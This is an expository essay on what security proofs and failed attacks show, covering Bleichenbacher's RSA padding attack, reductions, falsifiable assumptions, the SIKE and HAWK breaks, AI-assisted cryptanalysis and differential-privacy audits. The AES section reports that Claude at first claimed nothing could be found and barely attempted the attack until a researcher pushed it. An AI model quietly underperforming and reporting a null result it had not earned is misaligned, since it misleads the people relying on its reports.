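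With this extra access, an attacker can break schemes that are secure in the chosen-plaintext game. In counter mode, the sender uses the key and a counter to generate a stream of random-looking bits, and flips a message bit wherever the stream has a 1. Flipping one bit of the ciphertext therefore flips the same bit of the decrypted message. The attacker can flip a bit of the challenger's reply, ask for the decryption of the altered ciphertext, and flip that bit back in the result to recover the original message. Bellare and colleagues note that simple attacks with this access break all three schemes they had analysed, including CBC and counter mode.

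Many people regarded such attacks as theoretical, because real systems seldom decrypt messages for strangers. In 1998, Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* showed that an attacker needs much less than a full decryption. One target was version 3.0 of SSL, a protocol for protecting web traffic. The sender padded the data into a block that began with the bytes 00 and 02, then encrypted it with RSA. If a server decrypted a message and found the wrong format, it returned an error. The attacker therefore learned one bit of information from each message, namely whether the format was right.

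RSA treats the padded message as a number m and encrypts it as c = m^e mod n, where e and n are public. An attacker who has intercepted c can choose a number s and send the server c × s^e mod n, which decrypts to m × s mod n. If the server accepts the format, the decrypted number must begin with the bytes 00 02. This confines it to a narrow range, and so limits m to certain intervals. The attacker uses these intervals to choose the next s. Once one interval is left, each further acceptance roughly halves it, until a single value of m remains.

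Bleichenbacher estimated that the attack would take about a million messages for a 1024-bit key, nearly all of which the server would reject. The attacker never finds the private key. A proof covering only chosen-plaintext attackers would not have ruled out this attack, because those attackers get no replies from the server.

The standard's maintainers issued a new version, according to *New Attacks on PKCS#1 v1.5 Encryption*. In 2001 Manger described an attack on the new padding that needed little more than log2 n queries, or about a thousand for a 1024-bit key, if the software revealed how decryption had failed. TLS, the successor to SSL, dropped RSA key exchange in version 1.3, according to *Crypto Groundhog Day* (2022).

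### Turning an attacker into a problem-solver

Nobody can test a scheme against every possible attacker, so cryptographers use a *reduction*, a proof that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem that people believe is hard.

Goldwasser and Micali describe a simple example from Michael Rabin, whose encryption method squares the message modulo n, where n is the product of two large secret primes. Decrypting a message without the primes means finding a square root modulo n. If we had a box that could do this, we could use it to factor n by picking a random number i and giving the box i² mod n. That square has four roots, and the box's answer can't depend on which one we picked. So half the time it returns a root r other than i or −i, and the greatest common divisor of r − i and n is one of the secret primes.

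With n = 77 and i = 10, we give the box 100 mod 77, which is 23. If it returns 45, which is also a square root of 23 mod 77, we subtract 10 to get 35. The greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7, so n factors as 7 × 11.

The argument doesn't depend on how the box works, so it covers methods that nobody has invented yet. But Goldwasser and Micali point out that the box must work on a reasonable share of random numbers. English sentences make up a tiny fraction of all possible numbers, and a box that could decrypt only sentences wouldn't help with factoring, because if we gave it the square of a sentence, it would return the sentence we already had. Rabin's proof therefore doesn't rule out an attacker who can read everything people actually write.

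Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme closes this gap by encrypting each bit separately. A 0 becomes a random square modulo n, and a 1 becomes a random number that looks like a square but isn't. The assumption is that nobody can efficiently tell the two kinds of number apart without knowing the prime factors of n.

Suppose an attacker can distinguish two 1,000-bit messages with an advantage of 0.1. We can change one message into the other one bit at a time, in at most 1,000 steps. Over those steps, the attacker's chance of answering "right" changes by 0.1, so it must change by at least 0.0001 at some step. At that step, only one number in the ciphertext switches between a square and a lookalike. If we put an unknown number in that position, the attacker's answer gives us a slight clue about whether the number is a square or a lookalike.

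This reduction is *loose*, because an attacker with an advantage of 0.1 gives us a problem-solver with an advantage of only 0.0001. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, measure looseness by the *tightness gap*. If the attacker takes time T and succeeds with probability p, and the resulting solver takes time T′ and succeeds with probability p′, the gap is (T′ × p)/(T × p′). Using the two advantages as p and p′ and assuming equal times, the gap here is 1,000.

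A large gap can make a guarantee useless. Suppose the hard problem takes 2^80 steps to solve, which is about 38 million years at a billion steps per second. If the gap is a factor of 2^40, the proof guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2^40 steps, or about 18 minutes. The scheme may be much stronger, but the proof doesn't show it. To guarantee 2^80 steps, the designers would need a problem that takes 2^120 steps, which usually means longer keys and slower encryption.

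### The one-time pad

The security of the *one-time pad* doesn't depend on a problem being hard to solve. Two people share a key, a random string of bits as long as everything they will ever send. The sender uses up one key bit for each message bit, leaving the message bit alone if the key bit is 0 and flipping it if the key bit is 1. An attacker who sees a 1 in the ciphertext can't tell whether it was a 1 that stayed the same or a 0 that flipped, because the key bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1.

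The same is true of whole messages. For every message of the right length, exactly one key would produce the ciphertext the attacker sees, so the replies in the left-or-right game look the same whichever side the challenger encrypts. Every attacker therefore has zero advantage, even one with unlimited time and computing power. Claude Shannon, who introduced this standard of perfect security, showed that the one-time pad meets it.

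The guarantee still depends on the key being random, secret and never reused, and keys that long are usually impractical. It also covers only secrecy, so someone who can alter the ciphertext in transit can flip any bit of the message without knowing the message.

### What supports the claim

*Anomalous Look at Provable Security* (Wikström, 2019) sets out the usual argument that a practical cipher is secure. Cryptographers estimate how many steps any computer could run in the coming years. They judge from past attempts at a hard problem how likely it is that someone will find a way to solve it in that many steps. They then prove that breaking the cipher would also solve the problem, so the cipher is no more likely to be broken in that time than the problem is to be solved.

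In this argument, failed attempts serve only as evidence that the problem is hard. If that assumption is true, the reduction covers every attacker within the resource limit, not just those who have already lost the game.

Wikström also shows that an assumption can lose support without anyone refuting it. Suppose someone breaks one of two equally trusted assumptions and proves this without revealing which one. Everyone else must now treat each assumption as about 50% likely to be broken. Schemes that depend on either assumption become suspect, even though only one has been broken.

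### Koblitz and Menezes against Goldreich

Koblitz and Menezes (2007) argued in *Another look at "provable security"* that the theorem-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography, and that it leads to confusing and misleading papers. The article appeared online in January 2006, and Goldreich replied that November. Koblitz and Menezes's 2019 survey adds many later cases.

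Several of the cases involve *side channels*, which are leaks through how a system runs, such as how long it takes to respond. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that the way TLS combined CBC encryption with a check against tampering was secure, and assured users that existing implementations were safe. His proof left out the padding. Two years later, other researchers recovered parts of messages by timing how servers rejected altered ciphertexts. The designers of TLS reduced the difference in response times in 2006 and thought the rest was too small to exploit. In 2011 a different team proved the revised scheme secure as long as rejections don't reveal their cause. In 2013 AlFardan and Paterson broke the scheme by measuring the remaining time difference.

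Sometimes a security proof describes a different system from the one people use. When two Bluetooth devices set up a shared key, they exchange points on a curve, and their owner checks that both screens show the same six-digit number. In his 2009 security proof, Yehuda Lindell assumed that this number depended on both coordinates of each point, but in real Bluetooth it depended only on the first. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann showed that an attacker could replace the second coordinates with zeros without changing the number. The attack had a 25% chance of making both devices agree on a key the attacker knew.

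A definition can also give the attacker too little access. In the left-or-right game, the attacker must submit a whole message before it sees any ciphertext. A smart card might return each encrypted block immediately, letting the attacker choose the next block in response. Joux, Martinet and Valette showed that an attacker who can do this can defeat CBC encryption.

Koblitz and Menezes also warn against dismissing loose reductions as a technicality. For message authentication codes, which let a receiver check who sent a message, a proof for one user extends to n users with a tightness gap of n. That gap can reflect a real weakness, because an attack on one such scheme works n times faster when the attacker can target any of n users.

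Koblitz and Menezes also object to the range of attackers the class includes. In 2006 Mihir Bellare published a reduction for NMAC, a message authentication code, and concluded that a version using the MD5 hash function was secure up to about 2^44 queries. The reduction relied on a pair of messages that must exist but that nobody knows how to find. Its assumption therefore has to hold even against attackers who have such information, and they do much better than ordinary attackers. Koblitz and Menezes calculated that the guarantee covered at most 2^22 queries, or about four million. Including these better-informed attackers strengthens a theorem's conclusion, but it also makes the assumption stronger and harder to test.

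Goldreich called the claims in the original article "utterly wrong". An attacker acts after the designer has finished and will try whatever the designer didn't expect, so designers can justify assumptions about an attacker's computing power but not its strategy. For the same reason, Goldreich thinks relying on a designer's intuition is dangerous. It is better to assume that a simple, familiar task is hard than to assume directly that a complicated system is secure, because people can judge the simple assumption more easily.

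When schemes with proofs turned out to be insecure, Goldreich blamed inadequate definitions. For example, a scheme that sends the message unchanged keeps its key secret, so key secrecy is not an adequate definition of security. Goldreich also rejected the idea that the theory ignores how much security is lost in a reduction, since researchers can state exact limits on resources and calculate the loss.

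This defence fits the first TLS case well, because Krawczyk's theorem was correct for the system it described. But TLS users relied on a claim about real servers, so it didn't matter to them whether the error was in the proof or the definition. Koblitz and Menezes themselves accept that proofs usefully rule out whole categories of attack, so that testers can concentrate on the others. If a sound proof already covers the attackers in the game, one more failed attack of the same kind adds little evidence. A failed attempt to exploit a real server's timing or error messages can add much more, because it tests something the proof may have left out.

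## What do years of failed code-breaking show about an unproved assumption?

For nearly all practical schemes, nobody can prove that the problem underlying the security reduction is hard, so the security proof is only as convincing as the record of failed attempts to solve that problem.

Naor (2003) argued in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* that we can evaluate an assumption only if someone could show that it was false, if it were. Naor prefers to use a public challenge. The designer publishes a problem that people could solve if the assumption were false, and anyone can check a proposed solution. Without a challenge, a successful attacker might have no way to convince anyone. Hearing of no successful attacks would then be weak evidence that the assumption is true, because we would be unlikely to hear of one even if it were false.

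### Setting a challenge

Naor grades assumptions by how much work it takes to set a challenge and check an answer. The main difficulty is that an assumption may fail only in rare cases. Suppose one in a million products of two large primes were easy to factor. Anyone whose key used such a product would be at risk, but a challenger who published a single random product would almost certainly pick a hard one, so nobody would solve the challenge.

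A factoring challenge can avoid this problem. The challenger publishes a hash function, which here turns any number into a slightly shorter one called its fingerprint, and one target fingerprint. A solver wins by finding any two primes of the required length whose product has that fingerprint. The challenger makes the fingerprint just short enough that many millions of products share it, so they very likely include some of the easy ones. The challenge still fits on a page, and checking an answer takes only a multiplication, a hash and two primality tests. Naor calls assumptions that can be challenged in this way *efficiently falsifiable*.

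The RSA assumption is that, given numbers N, e and s, nobody can feasibly find a number a such that a^e mod N equals s. The fingerprint method fails here because the answer doesn't include the factors of N. A solver could choose an N that has the right fingerprint but is easy because it isn't a product of two large primes, and the checker might not be able to tell. The challenger therefore has to list the candidates for N. The list needs at least a million numbers to catch a weakness that affects one in a million. Naor calls this grade simply *falsifiable*.

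An assumption is only *somewhat falsifiable* if the checker may have to run the attacker's program. Naor's example is a variant of RSA in which the attacker can ask for as many solved examples as it likes, choosing each one after seeing the last. A challenge published in advance can't include the replies, because they depend on what the attacker asks. The inventor of an attack therefore has to hand over the program to prove that it works, whereas someone who factors a number can publish the factors and keep the method secret.

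The *knowledge-of-exponent* assumption doesn't fit any of the three grades. Everyone knows a prime P, a number g and another number h = g^x mod P, but x is secret. The attacker must produce the pair g^z mod P and h^z mod P for some z. With P = 23, g = 2 and h = 8, choosing z = 4 gives the pair 16 and 2. The assumption is that the only feasible way to make such a pair is to choose z first, so anyone who makes one must know z. More exactly, for every efficient program that outputs these pairs, another efficient program outputs them together with z.

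To refute this assumption, someone would have to exhibit a program that makes pairs and then show that no efficient program could also supply z. Running the example can't establish the second part, because it is a claim about all efficient programs. Years without a refutation are therefore weaker evidence for this assumption than the same number of years without a fast factoring method are for the hardness of factoring.

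Falsifiability isn't enough on its own. Naor imagines a cryptographer, Alice, who bases a new signature scheme on the assumption that nobody can forge signatures made with her new function and new hash. Her colleague Bob wonders whether this is any weaker than assuming the scheme is secure. The assumption might still be falsifiable, since Alice could publish a challenge to forge a signature.

Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, added the requirement that a hardness assumption be independent of the construction that relies on it, which would rule out Alice's assumption. They complained that cryptographers had begun to introduce many assumptions that were complicated to define and hard to separate from the schemes using them. Independence affects how much evidence a failed attack provides. People who have never heard of a particular scheme still try to factor large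 numbers, and each failure supports every scheme that depends on factoring. An assumption written for one scheme attracts only people interested in that scheme, so ten years without a successful attack may represent very little work.

### SIKE

SIKE was a method for two parties to agree on a secret key, designed to resist quantum computers. Microsoft offered $50,000 to anyone who could break a small version of it. In July 2022, SIKE reached the fourth round of a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to choose new encryption standards.

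In *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, posted to the contest's mailing list on 30 July, Doge Protocol (2022) shared a paper by Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru. Their program recovered a key for the smallest version proposed as a standard in 62 minutes on a single processor core. The largest version, designed to meet NIST's highest security level, took 20 hours and 37 minutes, only about 20 times as long. Two days later, in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, Sutherland (2022) put the time for Microsoft's prize challenge at under five minutes.

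In SIKE, two people, Alice and Bob, start from the same public elliptic curve. Each follows a secret chain of maps to another curve and publishes that curve. Recovering Bob's chain from the two curves alone appears to be hard. But to agree on a key, each must also publish where their chain sends two marked points, and an attacker can use this extra information to recover the secret.

An attacker guesses the first digit or two of Bob's secret, written in base 3, and uses the marked points to test the guess. The test combines two curves into a two-dimensional surface and follows a chain of maps from it. If the guess is right, the chain ends at a surface that splits back into two curves. A wrong guess almost never leads to such a surface, because they make up only about 10/p of the total, where p is a prime of at least 434 bits in the proposed versions. Once a guess passes the test, the attacker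 moves on to the next digits, and so doesn't have to try every possible secret.

The test relies on a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997. According to Sutherland, the marked points had always been a concern. So cryptographers had suspected the right part of the design, the theorem had been in print for 25 years, and there was a cash prize, yet nobody had published a break. Their failures were evidence that SIKE resisted the tools they normally used, but those tools couldn't expose the flaw. When that is possible, more failures by the same people can't bring the probability of a flaw close to zero.

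On the mailing list, David Jao, one of SIKE's designers, called the result legitimate and mentioned a possible repair using a different starting curve. By 10 August, a two-page paper claimed to break the repaired version too. The public challenge hadn't helped anyone find the flaw sooner, but it let outsiders confirm the break almost immediately.

### HAWK

HAWK was another candidate in a NIST contest, this one for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who wrote a message. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

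HAWK relies on the difficulty of finding the rotation that turns one lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, into another. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice if there was an efficient way to find one, but they left open whether there was. Claude found the symmetry and used it to speed up the search for the key.

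This break is less complete than SIKE's. The computation needed for the new attack still grows exponentially with key size, so doubling the key size would restore the intended security, but small keys were much of HAWK's appeal. The larger versions remain impractical to attack.

Specialists had already identified a weak spot in each design, the marked points in SIKE and the possible symmetry in HAWK. Years without an attack should count for less when a known question like this is unanswered. HAWK's two years of review had shown only that the reviewers hadn't found a usable symmetry, and it is hard to know how many had looked for one.

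The attack also came close to being another failure. Claude ran as several agents, and two of them investigated the key idea. The first rejected it as infeasible, but the second found a way to make it work, and after exchanging messages they agreed that they had an attack. If the first agent had been the only one to investigate, Anthropic might have recorded that a capable attacker had considered this approach and ruled it out.

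### An attacker who did not try

Anthropic's second target was the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher for two parties who share a key. AES encrypts a message by repeating a scrambling step, called a round. The version with 128-bit keys has ten rounds. Researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has.

At first, Claude reported that it had found nothing because there was nothing easy to find, and described AES as the most studied block cipher. A researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and so don't try. Claude then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas, and soon had some that helped against six-round AES. Over the next three days, the researcher sent only three substantive messages about the seven-round version. One told Claude not to switch to a different cipher, and the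 others told it not to settle for simple attacks. Claude then found a way to avoid one of the guesses that earlier attacks had needed, which made the best attack of its type on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster.

Claude barely carried out the attack in the early runs, so they were not null results. Treating them as evidence for AES's security would also have counted the same evidence twice, because Claude gave the cipher's reputation as its reason for stopping, and that reputation comes from earlier failures to break it.

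Human researchers can do the same thing. Suppose a cipher is flawed, and each of ten teams has an even chance of finding the flaw if it makes a full attempt. The chance that ten independent full attempts all fail is about one in a thousand. If nine of the teams give up after reading the first team's report, the chance that nobody finds the flaw is one in two. A long list of failures can therefore come from a few full attempts, especially when everyone believes the target is secure.

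Checking the AES result took longer than finding it. Nobody can run the attack, because it requires encryptions of 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, and two researchers spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack can be run in full, so anyone can confirm that it recovers a key. Naor had singled out efficient block ciphers, which include AES, as the most important case without a good public challenge.

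### The RSA records

Cryptographers measure progress in factoring with the RSA numbers, each of which is a published product of two secret primes. From 2020, the largest one publicly factored by general methods had 829 bits. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu announced the factors of RSA-260, which has 862 bits, on 3 September 2026. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors of an 896-bit number, which were found with Claude on 19 September. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them.

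The six years without a new record probably had more to do with how many people wanted to spend computing time and effort on one than with how close these numbers were to the limit of what people could do. The standard formula for the running time of the number field sieve, the best known factoring method for large numbers, suggests that 896 bits takes only about seven times as much work as 829. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that the 896-bit record used idle graphics processors.

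The records don't weaken the assumption that large RSA keys are secure, because they came from running a known method more efficiently. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a monitoring website, calls them "faster engineering, not a math break" and estimates that a 2048-bit number is still about 35 billion times harder to factor than the 896-bit one. That estimate assumes that nobody finds a better method. The failure to factor a 2048-bit number is almost no evidence for this assumption, since the known method is expected to fail at that size. The useful evidence is that mathematicians have looked for a better method and not found one.

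### Attackers who do not publish

On 2 December 2026, the NSA, the US agency that breaks codes and protects government communications, issued a joint statement with two other US agencies. They said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some cryptography in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed".

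Like any mathematical weakness, the weaknesses in these systems were there from the start, so everyone who had failed to find them had been attacking flawed systems. Those failures were still some evidence of security, but people who found them convincing had overestimated how likely the attackers were to find a flaw.

The companies haven't named the systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the NSA's technical guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect most web connections, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had believed. The guidance told operators to look for algorithms outside an approved list, which included a larger curve and RSA but not these curves. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) was less sure, because earlier NSA guidance had already specified the larger curve and RSA, so the list would have been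 the same with or without a new attack. This is a strong objection to drawing conclusions from the list. If Valsorda is right, the weakness went undetected through about forty years of public attempts to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which cryptographers first proposed in 1985.

All this makes it harder to interpret years without a published attack. Let r be the chance that a successful attack becomes public. If we assume that nobody believes false claims of success for long, then q0 is zero and the likelihood ratio for public silence is

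L = 1 − q1 × r.

Suppose attackers would find a flaw 90% of the time if one existed. If they always published the flaws they found, silence would give L = 0.1 and lower the probability of a flaw from 50% to about 9%. If they published only a tenth of the time, L would be 0.91 and the probability would fall only to about 48%.

The value of r is probably lowest for the most serious attacks, because these are the most useful to a spy agency and do the most damage if they become public. Consistent with this, Anthropic published full papers on HAWK and shortened AES, neither of which affected a working system, but in December it and OpenAI withheld their methods. So the lack of a published attack on an obscure candidate can be better evidence than the lack of one on a system that protects the world's banks, if equally good attackers have tried both.

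*Differential cryptanalysis* attacks ciphers by tracking how a small difference between two messages affects their encryptions. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method in 1990. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed that the company's designers had known it since 1974, when they were working on DES, the US encryption standard of the time. They used it to make DES stronger but kept it secret at the NSA's request, so for sixteen years most other designers couldn't test their ciphers against it. During those years, the lack of a published attack of this kind was no evidence that their ciphers would resist one.

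Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses in the December announcements. The NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, but the last American codebreaking successes with detailed public records date from the Second World War. Soghoian also understands that the experts who know about the new findings have had to promise secrecy. Their silence can't reassure anyone, because they would be silent whether the findings were minor or severe.

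Attackers can also decide not to look. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a report in The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography. Such an instruction lowers q1 as well as r. If OpenAI then reports no new attacks, outsiders will need to know whether anyone was still looking for them.

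### What the failures still support

The broken candidates are weaker evidence against cryptographers' methods than they might seem. NIST publishes proposals so that people can find flaws before anyone depends on them, and neither SIKE nor HAWK became a standard. Anthropic notes that several competitors of the standards NIST chose also turned out to be insecure. Each break is some evidence for the surviving candidates, because it shows that reviewers could find serious flaws in designs of this general kind. If no candidate had ever been broken, it would be hard to tell whether the designs were secure or the reviewers had missed their flaws.

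This defence doesn't apply to the December findings, which concern cryptography that people already use. It also leaves open how long a review has to last, since SIKE had passed three rounds before researchers broke it.

Safety margins provide a second kind of evidence. An attack on a shortened cipher shows how far attackers have got, which is more informative than knowing only that they haven't broken the full one. Claude's AES attack was much faster than earlier ones, but it reached only seven of the ten rounds, as earlier attacks had. Claude also found a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. It needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted messages and less than an hour on a desktop computer, whereas the best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Even after this improvement, 11 rounds remain. Safety margins protect best against gradual progress.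 They would have done little for SIKE, because an attack broke even the largest proposed version in less than a day.

The new post-quantum standards also appear to have held up. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses didn't affect these standards, which rely on different mathematics. Outsiders can't check this claim while the methods remain secret. Even if the claim is correct, it shows only that these particular weaknesses don't carry over, not that strong attackers tried to break the standards and failed.

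Separate research on lattice problems, published by Anthropic in November 2026, gives better evidence on that point. It covers the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum standards for agreeing on keys and for signatures, among others. A panel of cryptographers assessed the research in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main result is a quantum attack for which the number of operations grows much more slowly than expected as certain highly structured lattices get larger. The attack is impractical at the sizes people use, since it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards. The best earlier attacks need far fewer operations, but they are still impractical.

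After this result, Anthropic said that it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Valsorda thought the result should, if anything, increase confidence, because it showed that the AI companies were attacking the standards and that this was the best they had found. These views are compatible. An attack that exploits the lattices' structure makes a better one more likely in future, and CIRG expects improvements soon. But if capable attackers tried hard and got no closer than this, a practical break in the near term is less likely than it seemed before.

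CIRG found firmer support for schemes that use lattices without this special structure. Anthropic reported no improved attack on the mainstream versions, by ordinary or quantum computers, and the panel called this meaningful evidence for their security. It deserves more weight than most reports of failure because the same effort produced a new attack on structured lattices, so the attackers were evidently able to find something new in this area of mathematics. A flaw in unstructured lattices might still require quite different ideas.

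Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that confidence should depend on how well systems withstand rigorous scrutiny and adapt to discoveries, rather than on the absence of attacks. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the distinction is sound. To apply it, outsiders need to know how much scrutiny a system has had. CIRG has asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. The December announcements omit all of these details. With them, other cryptographers could begin to estimate q1 for a failed attack.

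## What can a failed privacy attack add to a differential privacy proof?

A proof of differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn about one person's data, even with unlimited computing power. Unlike most security proofs in cryptography, it doesn't assume that some problem is hard to solve. A failed attack can still add evidence that the proof is correct and that the code implements it correctly, since people make mistakes in both. Many systems that developers describe as private have no proof at all, and failed attacks are then the main evidence that they protect privacy.

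### The guarantee as a game

In a *membership inference* attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the data an algorithm used. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain infection, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person was infected.

A randomised algorithm M is differentially private, with limits ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

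Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ.

If delta is zero, one person's data can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely. Delta is a small allowance for outcomes that break this limit. It has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records, because otherwise an algorithm that published a randomly chosen person's record would count as differentially private.

For example, in randomised response, a survey technique, each person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 3/4 and lies with probability 1/4. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1. If the two true answers are equally likely beforehand, an attacker who assumes the reply is truthful will be right 75% of the time. More computing power can't improve on this, because nothing in the reply shows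 whether the person lied.

Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, write the general definition as a game, much like the left-or-right game for encryption:

1. The attacker chooses a dataset and two further records.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin to pick one of the two records, adds it to the dataset and trains a model.
3. The attacker studies the model and guesses which record the challenger added.

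In other versions, the attacker guesses whether the challenger added a single record or left it out. In the two-record game, the attacker's advantage is at most (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). If delta is negligible, an attacker wins at most 52.5% of games when epsilon is 0.1, 73% when it is 1 and 98% when it is 4. A cryptographer would call even 52.5% a break, but differential privacy permits some success, so an attack refutes a claim only if it wins more often than the stated epsilon and delta allow.

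The attacker in this game may know every other record in the dataset, so the guarantee is very strong for each individual, but it doesn't protect facts about the whole group. Salem and colleagues prove that an attacker who can't win this game may still infer a general property of the training data, such as the proportion of women in it.

### Turning an attack into a lower bound

In a *privacy audit*, the auditor plays the game many times. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes the usual procedure. In each run, the auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to include a planted record, called a *canary*, and then runs the algorithm. The attack gives the output a score, and the auditor counts scores on one side of a threshold as "present". The *true positive rate* (TPR) is how often the result is "present" when the canary was included, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is how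 often it is "present" when the canary wasn't.

Let S be the set of outputs that make the attack say "present". The definition of differential privacy then becomes

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

Subtracting delta, dividing by the false positive rate and taking logarithms gives the audit bound:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

For example, suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 2%, and delta is negligible. Epsilon must be at least ln(20), or about 3, so a developer who claims an epsilon of 1 is wrong. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the attack's "absent" answers and uses whichever bound is higher.

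These are the attack's true rates, which an auditor can only estimate. Suppose an attack makes no mistakes in 1,000 runs with the canary and 1,000 without it. Dividing by the observed false positive rate of zero would make epsilon infinite, but the true rate may not be zero. By the rule of three, the auditor can only be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below about 0.3% and, separately, 95% confident that the true positive rate is above about 99.7%. These limits give a lower bound on epsilon of ln(0.997/0.003), or about 5.8, which is the most any attack can demonstrate with this many runs. Requiring 95% confidence in both limits at once reduces the maximum to 5.60, the figure Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) report in *Adversary Instantiation*.

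Because of this maximum, an audit with 1,000 runs of each kind can't refute a developer's claim of an epsilon of 8, even if the algorithm publishes every record it receives. The chance of success against a flawed system, q1, is zero, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the failure is not evidence for the claim. A perfect attack would need about 9,000 runs of each kind to demonstrate an epsilon of 8.

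### An audit that exposed a false claim

The usual way to train a model with differential privacy is *DP-SGD*. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of records, calculates how each one would change the model (its gradient), and applies the average change. DP-SGD first clips the gradients, shrinking any above a fixed size, and then adds random noise. Clipping limits one person's influence on each update, and the noise hides the influence that remains.

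In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited a variant called Backpropagation Clipping. Its developers reported an epsilon of 0.21, about 30 times better than the previous state of the art, for a model that recognised handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy. At that epsilon, an attack's true positive rate can be at most about 1.23 times its false positive rate.

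The auditors gave an image of a digit the wrong label, added a checkerboard pattern to one corner and used it as the canary. They trained 100,000 models with the canary and 100,000 without it, then guessed that a model had been trained with it if the model's error on it was below a threshold. They guessed this for 4,922 of the models trained with the canary and 174 of those trained without it, a ratio of about 28. After allowing for chance, they concluded with near certainty that epsilon was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

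The fault was in the code, which divided by the batch size one time too many when calculating how much noise to add. With batches of 4,096 records, the noise was 4,096 times too weak. The developers accepted the finding and began to correct the code. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes.

Tramèr and colleagues could have rejected the claimed epsilon of 0.21 with 99% confidence after training only 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor. An audit this sensitive would probably have caught any error of that size, so its failure would have been fair evidence that the code had no such error. It would have been weak evidence against a smaller error, such as noise 10% below the required level. It also wouldn't have established an epsilon of 0.21, because the guarantee covers every possible record and the auditors tested only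 one canary at full scale. They say that a failure with this canary wouldn't have confirmed the model's privacy.

### How more access narrowed the gap

A proof gives an upper bound on epsilon, and an audit gives a lower bound. If the proven upper bound is 4 and the best attack demonstrates a lower bound of 0.5, the true value could be anywhere between them, assuming the proof is right and the code matches it. *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (2026) therefore calls an audit inconclusive, and "never a certificate of privacy", when its lower bound doesn't exceed the claimed epsilon.

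Researchers have tried to close this gap by giving the attacker more access. The table shows what several attacks demonstrated against DP-SGD when the proven limit was 4.

| Audit | What the attacker could do | Epsilon demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues (2020), standard membership inference | Examine the finished model | 0.04 |
| Jagielski and colleagues (2020), new poisoning attack | Insert specially designed records and examine the finished model | 0.46 |
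| Nasr and colleagues (2021), weakest attacker | Query the finished model about one ordinary record | 0.31 |
| Nasr and colleagues (2021), strongest attacker | See every update, insert updates and design the whole dataset | 3.6 |
| Steinke and colleagues (2023) | Insert many canaries and see every update in one training run | 1.8 |

The audits used different data and methods, so small differences between these figures mean little.

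Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, found that gradient clipping defeated many older attacks because those attacks inserted records with large gradients, which clipping shrinks. Their new attack changes the model in a direction in which ordinary records vary least, so even a small change stands out.

They also tried attacks on models trained with clipping but no noise, which have no privacy guarantee. A standard attack that inserts patterned images demonstrated an epsilon of at most 0.11 on pictures of clothing. An auditor who had seen only that result might have thought the training was very private. When training always started from the same model weights, the new attack demonstrated 4.54, the most that 500 trials could show at 99% confidence. When the starting weights were highly random, it demonstrated as little as 0.03. Random starting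 weights may protect privacy or may only weaken this attack, and the low figure doesn't show which.

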